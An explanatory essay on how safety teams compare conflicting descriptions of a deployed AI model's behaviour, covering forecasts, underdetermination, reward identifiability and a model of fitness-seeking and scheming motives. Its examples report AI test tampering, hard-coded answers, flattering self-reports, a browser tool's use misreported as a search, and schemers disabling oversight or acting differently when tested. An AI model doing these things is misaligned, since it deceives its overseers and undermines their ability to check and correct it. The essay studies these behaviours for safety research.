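# Comparing conflicting descriptions of how a deployed AI model behaves

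## What a behavioural description is and when it counts as adequate

A behavioural description of an AI model is a statement that implies how likely the model is to act in given ways in given situations. Examples are "this assistant gives up correct answers when users push back" and "this assistant wants high marks from whoever grades it". Developers write such descriptions before they release a model, auditors write them after testing it, and users form their own. Several descriptions of one model can predict its behaviour well and still disagree about what causes it. A coding assistant that tampers with a failing test may be seeking reward, playing a character who cuts corners, or misreading its instructions, and each explanation would call for a different fix. Comparing such descriptions first requires settling what they are about and how well a description must predict behaviour before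 a safety team should rely on it.

### The model and the product around it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* divides training into two phases. In pre-training, developers feed the network the openings of existing texts and adjust its parameters to give higher probability to the words that came next. In post-training, which the paper calls fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the network's responses, and developers adjust the parameters further to make highly rated kinds of response more common. The parameters then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

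Users rarely interact with the network alone. A business that builds on it usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and may connect tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers of ChatGPT. Any of these can change while the network stays the same. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. It also addressed some of that model's behaviour problems largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and left the training work to later releases. A statement that was true of claude.ai after that update could be false of the same network with a different prompt.

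### The five parts of a description

A description complete enough to test has five parts. Its subject is what it describes, which may be the trained network, the assistant character that the network produces, or the whole product with its prompt and tools. Its scope is the range of situations it claims to cover. Its grain is how finely it sorts behaviour, from single words to broad traits. Its forecasts are the probabilities one can derive from it. Its posits are the things its author assumes exist behind the behaviour, such as a goal, a belief or a mechanism.

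*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) contains a case small enough to show all five. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. Gemma usually stated that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. The function's parameters are named "max" and "min", although the arithmetic does not use them as a maximum and a minimum. The researchers then made a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to a prompt that tests whether the behaviour changes too. After they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30.

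| Part | In the Gemma case |
|---|---|
| Subject | The trained network Gemma-3-27B, in its instruction-tuned form |
| Scope | Requests to explain code whose parameter names suggest a range |
| Grain | Whether a response misstates the range, yes or no |
| Forecasts | Frequent errors with names like max/min or upper/lower, few with a/b or multiplier/offset |
| Posit | A reliance on the names at the expense of the arithmetic |

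Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation only as a claim about behaviour that prompt experiments can test, and make no claim about the network's internal computation. Most descriptions in circulation are less complete. For example, "Claude is honest" has no stated scope, and a reader cannot tell whether "Claude" refers to the network or the product.

### Kinds of description and where they come from

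The earlier example of a coding assistant that edits a failing test can be described in five ways. A trait description, such as "it cuts corners", records a tendency and assumes little else. A goal description might be "it is after a passing grade". A character description might portray the assistant as a contractor in a hurry to finish. A rule description might be "when the instruction names an outcome, it takes the shortest route to that outcome". A mechanism description would identify some part of the network that makes edits to test files more likely after an error message appears. In practice, authors mix these kinds of description freely.

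Safety teams draw on four main sources, each with its own slant. Developers' documents are the most explicit. OpenAI's Model Spec is largely a rule description, with hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override and defaults that they can. *Claude's Constitution* is closer to a character description and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI usually aims to keep its Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. One of several reasons it gives for the gap is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that Claude may fall short of the text, and it covers only the mainline, general-access models.

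Audits start from observed behaviour. Anthropic has run its open-source toolbox Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model, the "auditor", simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a second, the "judge", scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as steps to make scenarios more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The headline results can be very coarse. For example, Anthropic summed up the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

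User logs come closer to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the candidate model, and counts the misbehaviour. The output is a table of expected rates for 20 categories, which is a behavioural description with forecasts and no posits. It does not cover all ChatGPT use. The main analysis in the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), excluded enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to such use of their data.

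A model's own report is the easiest source to obtain, but a poor one for general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve model configurations how often they would do things such as cave to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, then compared the answers with measured rates on nine evaluations. The average correlation was +0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28. The self-reports were also flattering, with models giving themselves rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than they gave a generic agent.

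### The intentional stance

Goal and character descriptions explain a system in terms of beliefs and desires, and the usual justification for this comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The essay *Making the "stance" explicit* applies Dennett's scheme to AI. The physical stance explains a system by how its parts interact, as when a researcher traces which neurons in a network fired. The design stance explains it by what it is for, as when we say that a thermometer shows 20 degrees because its function is to track temperature. The intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. For example, we can predict that a friend will get up if we know that she wants coffee and believes there is some in the next room. Predicting this from her neurons or her evolutionary history would be harder. One can take any of these stances towards any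 system, but some are more useful than others, and talking about what a thermometer "wants" doesn't help explain or predict what it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein trace a stronger view, interpretationism, to Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires whenever they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever its internal structure. The objection they take most seriously is that a small change in a prompt's wording can change a language model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to identify a single goal behind that behaviour. They offer two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no goal related to the poem written yesterday. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the variety. The first reply limits the goal to a single conversation, so it can't be used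 to predict behaviour in the next one. The second applies across conversations, but "pleasing the user" has to rule out some behaviour or it will fit every transcript. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open.

Safety work is hard to do without the terms "belief" and "goal". Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes a war has broken out differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal, even though the concept of war is active in both. A description that doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals would miss that difference.

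### From words to forecasts

A description such as "Gemma relies on parameter names" contains no numbers, so to get forecasts from it, researchers give it to a person or a second model, who predicts what the described model will do in new cases. The same predictor also judges those cases without the description, and the difference between the two scores is the description's contribution. Judging an explanation by the forecasts it enables is called simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a two-phase experiment of this kind, with both human participants and language models as predictors.

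Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed its answer about a patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, explaining that it should not take active measures, but when the sexes were swapped it went against that principle and chose to swerve into the men.

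Mayne and colleagues give a more favourable picture of self-reports than Blandfort and Pawar do, and scope probably accounts for much of the difference. Mayne and colleagues tested a model's explanations of a decision it had just made on closely similar cases, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across whole classes of situation. The two teams do disagree about privileged self-knowledge, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, even stronger ones.

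The main flaw of the method is that a predictor can score well by using its own knowledge instead of the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers, such as one that assigns a biography to a profession. They balanced the cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, and a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Predictors that received only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least two fifths of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved the scores little. One explanation method summed up the class "dentist" with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", and the two earned the same average score on the set of medical professions that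 included dentists.

Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_1" did not solve the problem. An empty "explanation" that only revealed which label stood for which class then beat every real method. Poché and colleagues do not conclude that predictors ignore explanations, and they saw the clearest gains where the classification was hard. They recommend using more cases where the classifier errs, adding an empty explanation of this kind as a control, and trying several predictors.

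A predictor can correctly forecast some of a deployed assistant's behaviour from what it already knows about assistants in general, without using the description being tested. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average measured behaviour of the other models correlated at +0.53 with that of the model under test, which was better than any method that involved questioning the model. A predictor given the description "It is helpful and refuses dangerous requests" would therefore make many correct forecasts, but almost none of them because of the description. A fair test needs a generic description of an AI assistant as a second baseline.

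### Predictive adequacy

A description has predictive adequacy when it forecasts a model's behaviour on unseen cases better than a stated baseline, by enough for the purpose at hand. Whether it qualifies can depend on the baseline. Williams and colleagues used a simulated deployment to forecast rates of behaviour for GPT-5.4, and compared the forecasts with two baselines. The forecasts were closer to the real rate than estimates from OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. They did better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but were no better overall, mainly because many rates had barely changed. Among the categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they did better in 8 of 11. A team that wants warning of what a new release will change has reason to use these forecasts, but the previous model's rates would have served about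 as well for a general table of rates.

Averages also hide the errors that matter most. Across several releases, the median forecast in OpenAI's study was off by a factor of only 1.5. But Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

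Rarer behaviour may never enter the score at all. Suppose a failure occurs with probability ε per conversation, and that tests and deployment draw independently on the same mix of conversations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that the failure is absent from m tests and then appears at least once in N deployed conversations:

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N] ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

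If a model fails in one of every ten million conversations, a million tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures. The description "it never does this" would then match every test result and be right about 99.99999 per cent of real conversations, but it would miss about ten incidents in a hundred million deployed conversations. If the failure is detailed help with a chemical weapon, even one incident is too many, so adequacy for such cases needs to be stated separately from the average.

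Extrapolation can close part of the gap between testing and deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each sampled test query was to produce a harmful output, including queries that had so far produced none. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. In 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts, they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten. The method requires that someone has already named the behaviour to look for and that deployment resembles the test. Where neither condition holds, measured rates can't support a forecast. It has to rest instead on a posited goal or mechanism that the describer expects to operate in deployment too, even though more than one goal may fit the test results.

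## Why several conflicting descriptions can fit the same behaviour

Philosophers of science speak of underdetermination when the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a customer who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is transient, because looking in her bag would show which she bought. Underdetermination is permanent when no possible evidence could decide between the accounts. Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's mechanics, which predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

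Conflicting descriptions of an AI model can fit the same behaviour because the observations so far are too limited or because the descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. Suppose one auditor writes "it edits failing tests when it cannot fix the code" and another writes "it does so only when nobody reviews its work". If every transcript so far comes from an unreviewed session, both descriptions fit, and a batch of reviewed sessions would separate them. Now suppose that two descriptions posit different goals but imply the same probability for every action in every situation. No number of transcripts could separate those, but recordings of what happens inside the neural network might. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a similar point about science in general. They argued that new instruments change what counts as observable, so theories that nobody can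 tell apart today may become distinguishable later.

A failed forecast doesn't always eliminate a description. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups, so a failed forecast shows only that something in the group is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, assumed an unknown planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they assumed another planet, but it did not exist. Similarly, if a model passes up an easy reward, someone who believes that it seeks reward can suppose that it missed the opportunity or suspected a trap. Either explanation may be true, but if the description's defenders can explain away any result in this way, it makes no forecasts.

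### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described the same problem in data analysis and named it the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. The effect is that many different equations predict a set of data with about the same error. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. Breiman gives three equations to show what such near-ties might look like. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

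For a safety team, the deployed network corresponds to the data and the descriptions to the equations. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now list or represent all the near-equal solutions for some classes of model, including decision trees. But nobody can list every plain-English description of a language model, so a safety team can only compare those that somebody has thought of.

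Knowing how developers trained a network doesn't remove the problem, because the same training procedure can produce networks that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on unseen data of the kind used in training. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The retrained versions matched each other on the usual evaluation but varied on stress tests, which probe behaviour that evaluation leaves out. A flaw in the training data would not explain this variation, since it should have given every version the same defects. A description correct for one model may therefore be wrong for a retrained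 version with identical benchmark scores.

### How rare disagreements escape testing

The disagreement set of two descriptions is the set of situations in which they forecast different behaviour. If it is small, a sample of conversations can miss it entirely, just as tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose two descriptions differ on 1 conversation in 10,000, and a team draws 10,000 conversations independently from real use. The probability that the sample contains no relevant conversation is

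(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a team that samples 10,000 conversations at random has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no cases, while a service with a million conversations a day has about 100 cases daily. The team would need to sample about 30,000 conversations to reduce the chance of seeing none to 5 per cent, and about 46,000 to reduce it to 1 per cent.

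Even a sample that contains a relevant case may not be enough to tell the descriptions apart. If one description gives an action a probability of 60 per cent and the other gives it 40, seeing the action once favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. Average scores won't help much, since the two descriptions' accuracy over all conversations can differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. The team would do better to find where the descriptions disagree and test the model there.

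Larger samples don't help when two descriptions disagree only about conditions the tests don't cover. For example, if they differ only about what a model does when it believes nobody is testing it, both will fit any number of tests that the model recognises as tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this case formally. Classical methods for inferring an agent's objective assume that the agent doesn't react to how the observer collects the data. That assumption fails when a model is aware of evaluation and testing is finite, and behaviour alone may then not be enough to identify a single objective.

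### Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. In the usual setting, the agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

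Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a way to change the rewards without changing the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and s′ is the state it leads to. This is potential-based reward shaping. Over a whole run, the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every policy.

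For example, a coding agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can deliver a rough program immediately for a reward of 6, or write tests and then deliver a sound program for a reward of 10. The second reward comes one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent writes tests. If the state "tests written" is then given a potential of 5 and every other state 0, writing tests earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and delivering the program afterwards earns 10 − 5 = 5, or 4.5 after discounting. The total is still 9, and the quick route is still worth 6. One observer could write that the agent cares only about the finished program and another that it also values having tests, and both would predict the same choices.

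Moving the agent to a new environment would not distinguish between these two descriptions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes shaping as the only additive change to rewards that preserves the best policies regardless of how actions lead to new states. For the same reason, the ambiguity doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict what an agent that follows the best policy will do.

Other ambiguities do affect forecasts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions no amount of behavioural data can distinguish. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 10 for x and −8 for y. Both average 1, so the agent has the same reason to take the action under either.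 If x becomes nine times as likely as y in deployment, the averages become 1 and 8.2, and the agent's choices may differ. More generally, the paper proves that for any expected rewards we choose for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward function produces them and still fits the training behaviour perfectly. This holds even with unlimited training data, provided that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

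*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarises a more hopeful result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. An observer who can design environments and watch an agent in each one can, in principle, identify its goal. This requires full observability and an agent that pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language models make mistakes, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that designed experiments can reveal more about a goal than logs of ordinary use.

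### When the agent may be irrational or mistaken

Once an agent can make mistakes, an observer has to infer its competence along with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They then define an opposite planner, −p, which does with R whatever p would do with −R. Applied to −R, the opposite planner gives

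−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A rational agent with reward R acts exactly like an anti-rational agent with reward −R. A chess player who wants to win and picks the best moves for winning plays exactly like one who wants to lose and picks the worst moves for losing. You can't tell them apart by watching more games, because they would choose the same move in every position.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first account over the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Flipping two signs turns a program for one account into a program for the other, so neither can be much longer than the other in a language that makes this easy. Some uninformative accounts are also among the simplest, such as a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour, or a reward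 function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does.

The argument about R and −R is sound, but it shows only that the two programs have comparable lengths, not equal ones. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of ten bits would make one account about 1,000 times as probable as the other. Which account is shorter depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. In the simplest case the lengths hardly differ, since "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally short instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann have less support for their further claim that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the empty ones. They state it as a conjecture and argue for it mainly from how complex human biases are. An AI system trained for a narrow task might well have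 a short and sensible description.

People settle the chess case by assuming that players are roughly competent at what they are trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they cannot be inferred from observation alone. In safety work, competence is often in dispute. A model that does badly on a safety task may lack the skill or may be failing on purpose.

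Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. For example, a coding assistant that hard-codes the answer to a faulty test may want the reward, or it may want to do what its developers intend and wrongly believe that they intend it to hard-code the answer. These two accounts predict different behaviour once the developers convince the assistant that they don't want hard-coded answers. A team that can't run such a test can still ask which actions remain possible in a new situation, given the team's uncertainty about the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach.

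### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model applies this problem to the motives that training could give an AI. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to forecast behaviour, without claiming that the network contains a distinct "motivation" mechanism. Reinforcement learning scores the AI's behaviour and strengthens the patterns that contributed to high-scoring actions.

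Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates its work. In simplified form, the causal graph is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences, such as power

Each arrow means "causes", and "influence in deployment" means that the cognitive pattern still shapes the AI's behaviour after release. To assess a motivation, one finds its aim on the graph, works out what a competent agent with that aim would do in training, and follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment. The motivations that increase it most are the "fittest". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* restates the three main families of maximally fit motivation and notes that others are possible.

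| Family | Position of the aim on the graph | Reason for scoring well in training | Possible behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | At influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | A high score is the aim itself or leads directly to it | Continues to do whatever training or evaluation would favour |
| Schemers | After influence in deployment, for example at long-term power | A low score could lead training to remove the motive | Seeks power, for example by disabling oversight |
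| Kludges of narrower motives | Mostly before reward, for example at passing tests | Together, the motives cover everything that earns reward | Depends on the motives, and may look much like training |

Suppose a faulty test case in training rejects correct code. A reward-seeker hard-codes the expected answer because that earns reward. A schemer does the same to avoid being changed by training, and a kludge does it because one of its motives is to pass tests. An assistant that only wanted to write correct code would score lower, so the flawed reward favours other motives over the one the developers intended. After release, the assistant that hard-coded the answer might find a way to switch off its monitoring. A schemer would have a reason to use it. A reward-seeker would have one only if this affected its reward, and a kludge might have none.

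The families match in training behaviour by definition, because each contains only motives that produce the most strongly selected behaviour. Selection therefore doesn't favour one family over another, and the forecast depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, meaning everything else that makes a motive more or less likely to develop. These priors favour different families. Almost any of the many possible long-term goals could lead to scheming, which favours schemers. One general motive may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones, which favours schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges. The variety of training also matters. Training with only a few kinds of reward may produce an AI with one narrow motive for each, whereas in the toy model of *Physics of RL* more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

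Developers' own tests add another round of selection. If developers credibly offer a high reward for a harmful act, a strict reward-seeker should accept and reveal itself, but a schemer has reason to refuse because it needs to reach deployment. Discarding models that fail this test could therefore leave the more competent schemers in place. Experiments on reward-seeking have begun to test these kinds of predictions.

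### Objections to the model

One critic objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This weakens the case for expecting schemers, but the three families would still be hard to tell apart in training. Another critic argued that the first dangerous AI systems will probably be far from optimal, which makes the priors more important than fitness. Mallen does not expect those systems to be maximally fit either. If they aren't, their motives may be detectable in training after all, from the rewards they fail to collect.

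A more serious difficulty is that the causal graph shows a single episode, so it can't represent the order of events in training. An AI penalised early in training for a crude form of cheating, for example, may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model would be of little use if such effects were strong. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates one version, a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in which a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what the training strengthens.

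Developers also shape motives with written principles and example conversations, and one critic thought the model handled these badly. Mallen answered that the graph can include any selection process, not just reward. That makes the model more general, but a graph that can accommodate every influence on training would rule out very little. The same critic questioned sorting motives into families at all, since an AI from any of the three could behave well or badly. Mallen replied that schemers are far more dangerous, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise calls fitness-seekers safer in many ways.

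Oliver Habryka pointed out that the model leaves out reflection, the process by which an AI might reconsider its own motives. Mallen later conceded this and added that reflection and deliberation might even be the main cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects motives to change during deployment, particularly if AI systems gain better memory, more communication between copies and more control over their own learning. A description could then be accurate at release and become false later, even if the developer changed nothing.

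## How to tell contradictory descriptions from complementary ones

Two descriptions of a model can sound like opposites and both be true. Suppose two auditors study the same assistant. One writes description A, "it defers to users", and the other writes description B, "it holds to its own judgement". Both look at disagreements, meaning conversations in which the assistant gives a view and the user objects, and they count the assistant as deferring if its final answer follows the user. It defers in 80 per cent of disagreements in personal-advice chats and 20 per cent of those in coding tasks.

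To compare descriptions A and B, a safety team can check whether they have the same subject, then the same scope, then the same level of detail. The team then derives forecasts from each description, finds the cases where the forecasts differ, and compares what the descriptions posit. The order matters because a difference in forecasts means little until the team knows that both descriptions concern the same thing.

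### Subject, scope and grain

A difference in subject is easy to miss when both auditors use the same name for what they tested. Suppose A is based on tests of a wellbeing app whose system prompt tells the assistant to support users' decisions, and B is based on tests of the same network in a code editor with no such instruction. A and B can both be true because they describe different products. Neither auditor tested how the network behaves without those prompts. For the rest of the example, assume A and B describe a single product with one prompt and one set of tools.

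Scope comes next. If A's author read only advice chats and B's author read only coding tasks, each can add that limit to the description, and the conflict largely disappears. If both insist that their descriptions cover every conversation, it remains, and an overall average won't settle it. When a fraction p of disagreements come from advice chats, the overall rate of deference is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

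A customer whose chats are 90 per cent advice would measure 74 per cent and agree with A, while one whose chats are 10 per cent advice would measure 26 per cent and agree with B. The assistant behaves the same way for both customers in each kind of conversation.

Descriptions can also appear to conflict because auditors score different parts of the same behavior. Suppose the assistant usually defends its view once and gives way when the user objects again. An auditor who scores the first reply to an objection will report that it holds firm, and one who scores the final answer will report that it defers. Reports can also differ if one auditor scores what the assistant says and another scores what it does, for example when it writes that it still prefers another software library and then installs the one the user asked for. The auditors need to agree on what they are counting before they compare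 rates.

To compare explanations of a single action, we also need to check which question each one answers. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, uses the example of Willie Sutton, an American bank robber who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks and not convenience stores. An unhappy childhood might explain why he robbed anyone at all, and both answers can be true. Suppose our assistant advises a user to keep her job, then defers to her after her third objection. "Because this was a personal matter" explains why it deferred here when it would have held firm about code. "Because she kept objecting" explains why it deferred at the third objection and not the first.

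### Forecasts, the disagreement set and posits

Suppose each auditor extends the rate from one kind of conversation to all of them. Description A then implies 80 per cent deference everywhere and description B implies 20 per cent, so the disagreement set contains every conversation in which a user objects to the assistant's view. If the auditors instead limit A to advice chats and B to coding tasks, the disagreement set shrinks to conversations that belong to both kinds, such as one in which a user asks whether to rewrite a hobby project in another programming language to improve their job prospects. The team can test such conversations, or redraw the scopes so that only one description covers them.

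An empty disagreement set does not show that two descriptions agree, because they may never cover the same case. For instance, neither of the limited descriptions implies anything about a dispute over tax, so a team that relies on the pair would have no forecast for that case.

The last step is to compare posits. A's author might explain the deference by saying that the assistant wants users' approval, and B's author might explain the firmness by saying that it trusts its own judgement about code. One assistant could have both traits, as many people do. But suppose A's author writes that the assistant defers because it has no views of its own, and B's author writes that it holds firm because it has views and stands by them. These posits can't both be true, even if A's author makes forecasts only about advice and B's author only about code, because limiting the scope of a forecast doesn't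 limit a claim about what the assistant is like in general.

### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Each description translates into the other without loss | "Defers in 80% of advice disagreements" and "keeps its view in 20% of them" |
| One contains the other | One description implies the other, but not the reverse | "Defers in 80% of advice and 20% of coding disagreements" and "defers in 80% of advice disagreements" |
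| Complementary by subject | Both can be true, because they describe different things | A for the wellbeing app, B for the code editor |
| Complementary by scope | Both can be true, because they cover different situations | A for advice chats, B for coding tasks |
| Complementary by grain | Both can be true, because they sort behaviour differently | "Holds firm in its first reply" and "has usually given way by the end" |
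| Contradictory in forecasts | Subject, scope and grain match, but the probabilities can't both be right | "Defers 80% of the time in every kind of conversation" and "defers 20% of the time in every kind" |
| Contradictory in posits alone | The forecasts don't conflict, but the posits can't both be true | "Has no views of its own" and "has views and stands by them" |

Contradictory descriptions can both be false. Given the measured rates, A and B are each wrong about one of the two kinds of conversation if they are taken to cover every conversation, so a team that chose the better one would still have a poor description.

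Whether one description contains another can depend on facts outside both. If the assistant defers in 90 per cent of disagreements about relationships and 70 per cent of those about money, the team can derive a rate of 80 per cent for advice as a whole only if it knows that the two topics are equally common and make up all the advice chats.

### A definition of incompatible explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines incompatible explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find human-understandable algorithms inside neural networks. Two explanations are incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a simplification strategy but posit different computational abstractions. The explanatory goal is the behaviour to be explained, such as a small network's ability to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The simplification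 strategy is the method of leaving out detail. One strategy is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, and another is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. A computational abstraction is an algorithm plus a map showing which parts of the network carry it out. Two explanations with the same goal and strategy therefore conflict if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

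Méloux and colleagues hold the goal and the strategy fixed because explanations often differ in these respects without contradicting each other. Philosophers called explanatory pluralists point out that two explanations can coexist if they address different behaviours or simplify to different degrees. Even with both the goal and the strategy fixed, many incompatible explanations passed the field's tests in experiments on very small networks.

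For behavioural descriptions, the explanatory goal corresponds to subject and scope, the simplification strategy roughly to grain, and the computational abstraction to the posits. But the definition needs some changes. Méloux and colleagues compare explanations of an already fixed behaviour, so the explanations can conflict only over what produces it. Behavioural descriptions can also conflict in their forecasts about new cases, so the table has a separate verdict for forecasts. Location can usually be left out, because a description such as "It wants approval" implies nothing about which part of the network is responsible.

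Two different explanations of a model's behavior can both be true, although Méloux and colleagues count any difference in algorithm or location as an incompatibility. An assistant might want both the user's approval and high marks from a grader, and either motive might be enough to produce a given reply. Two separate parts of a network could also carry out the same algorithm. Two explanations contradict each other only if they can't both be true, for instance because each says that a different motive explains all of the assistant's deference. Anyone who writes "because it wants approval" should therefore state whether other motives might contribute.

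### Conditions on context

Personality psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a century of attempts to show that a person who is, for example, more conscientious than others in one situation is also more conscientious in the next. The correlations were usually low, though above zero. Researchers commonly responded by averaging each person's behaviour over many situations and treating the variation as error. Mischel and Shoda compare this to studying only climate. Averages correctly predict that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles, but they do little to predict particular changes in the weather.

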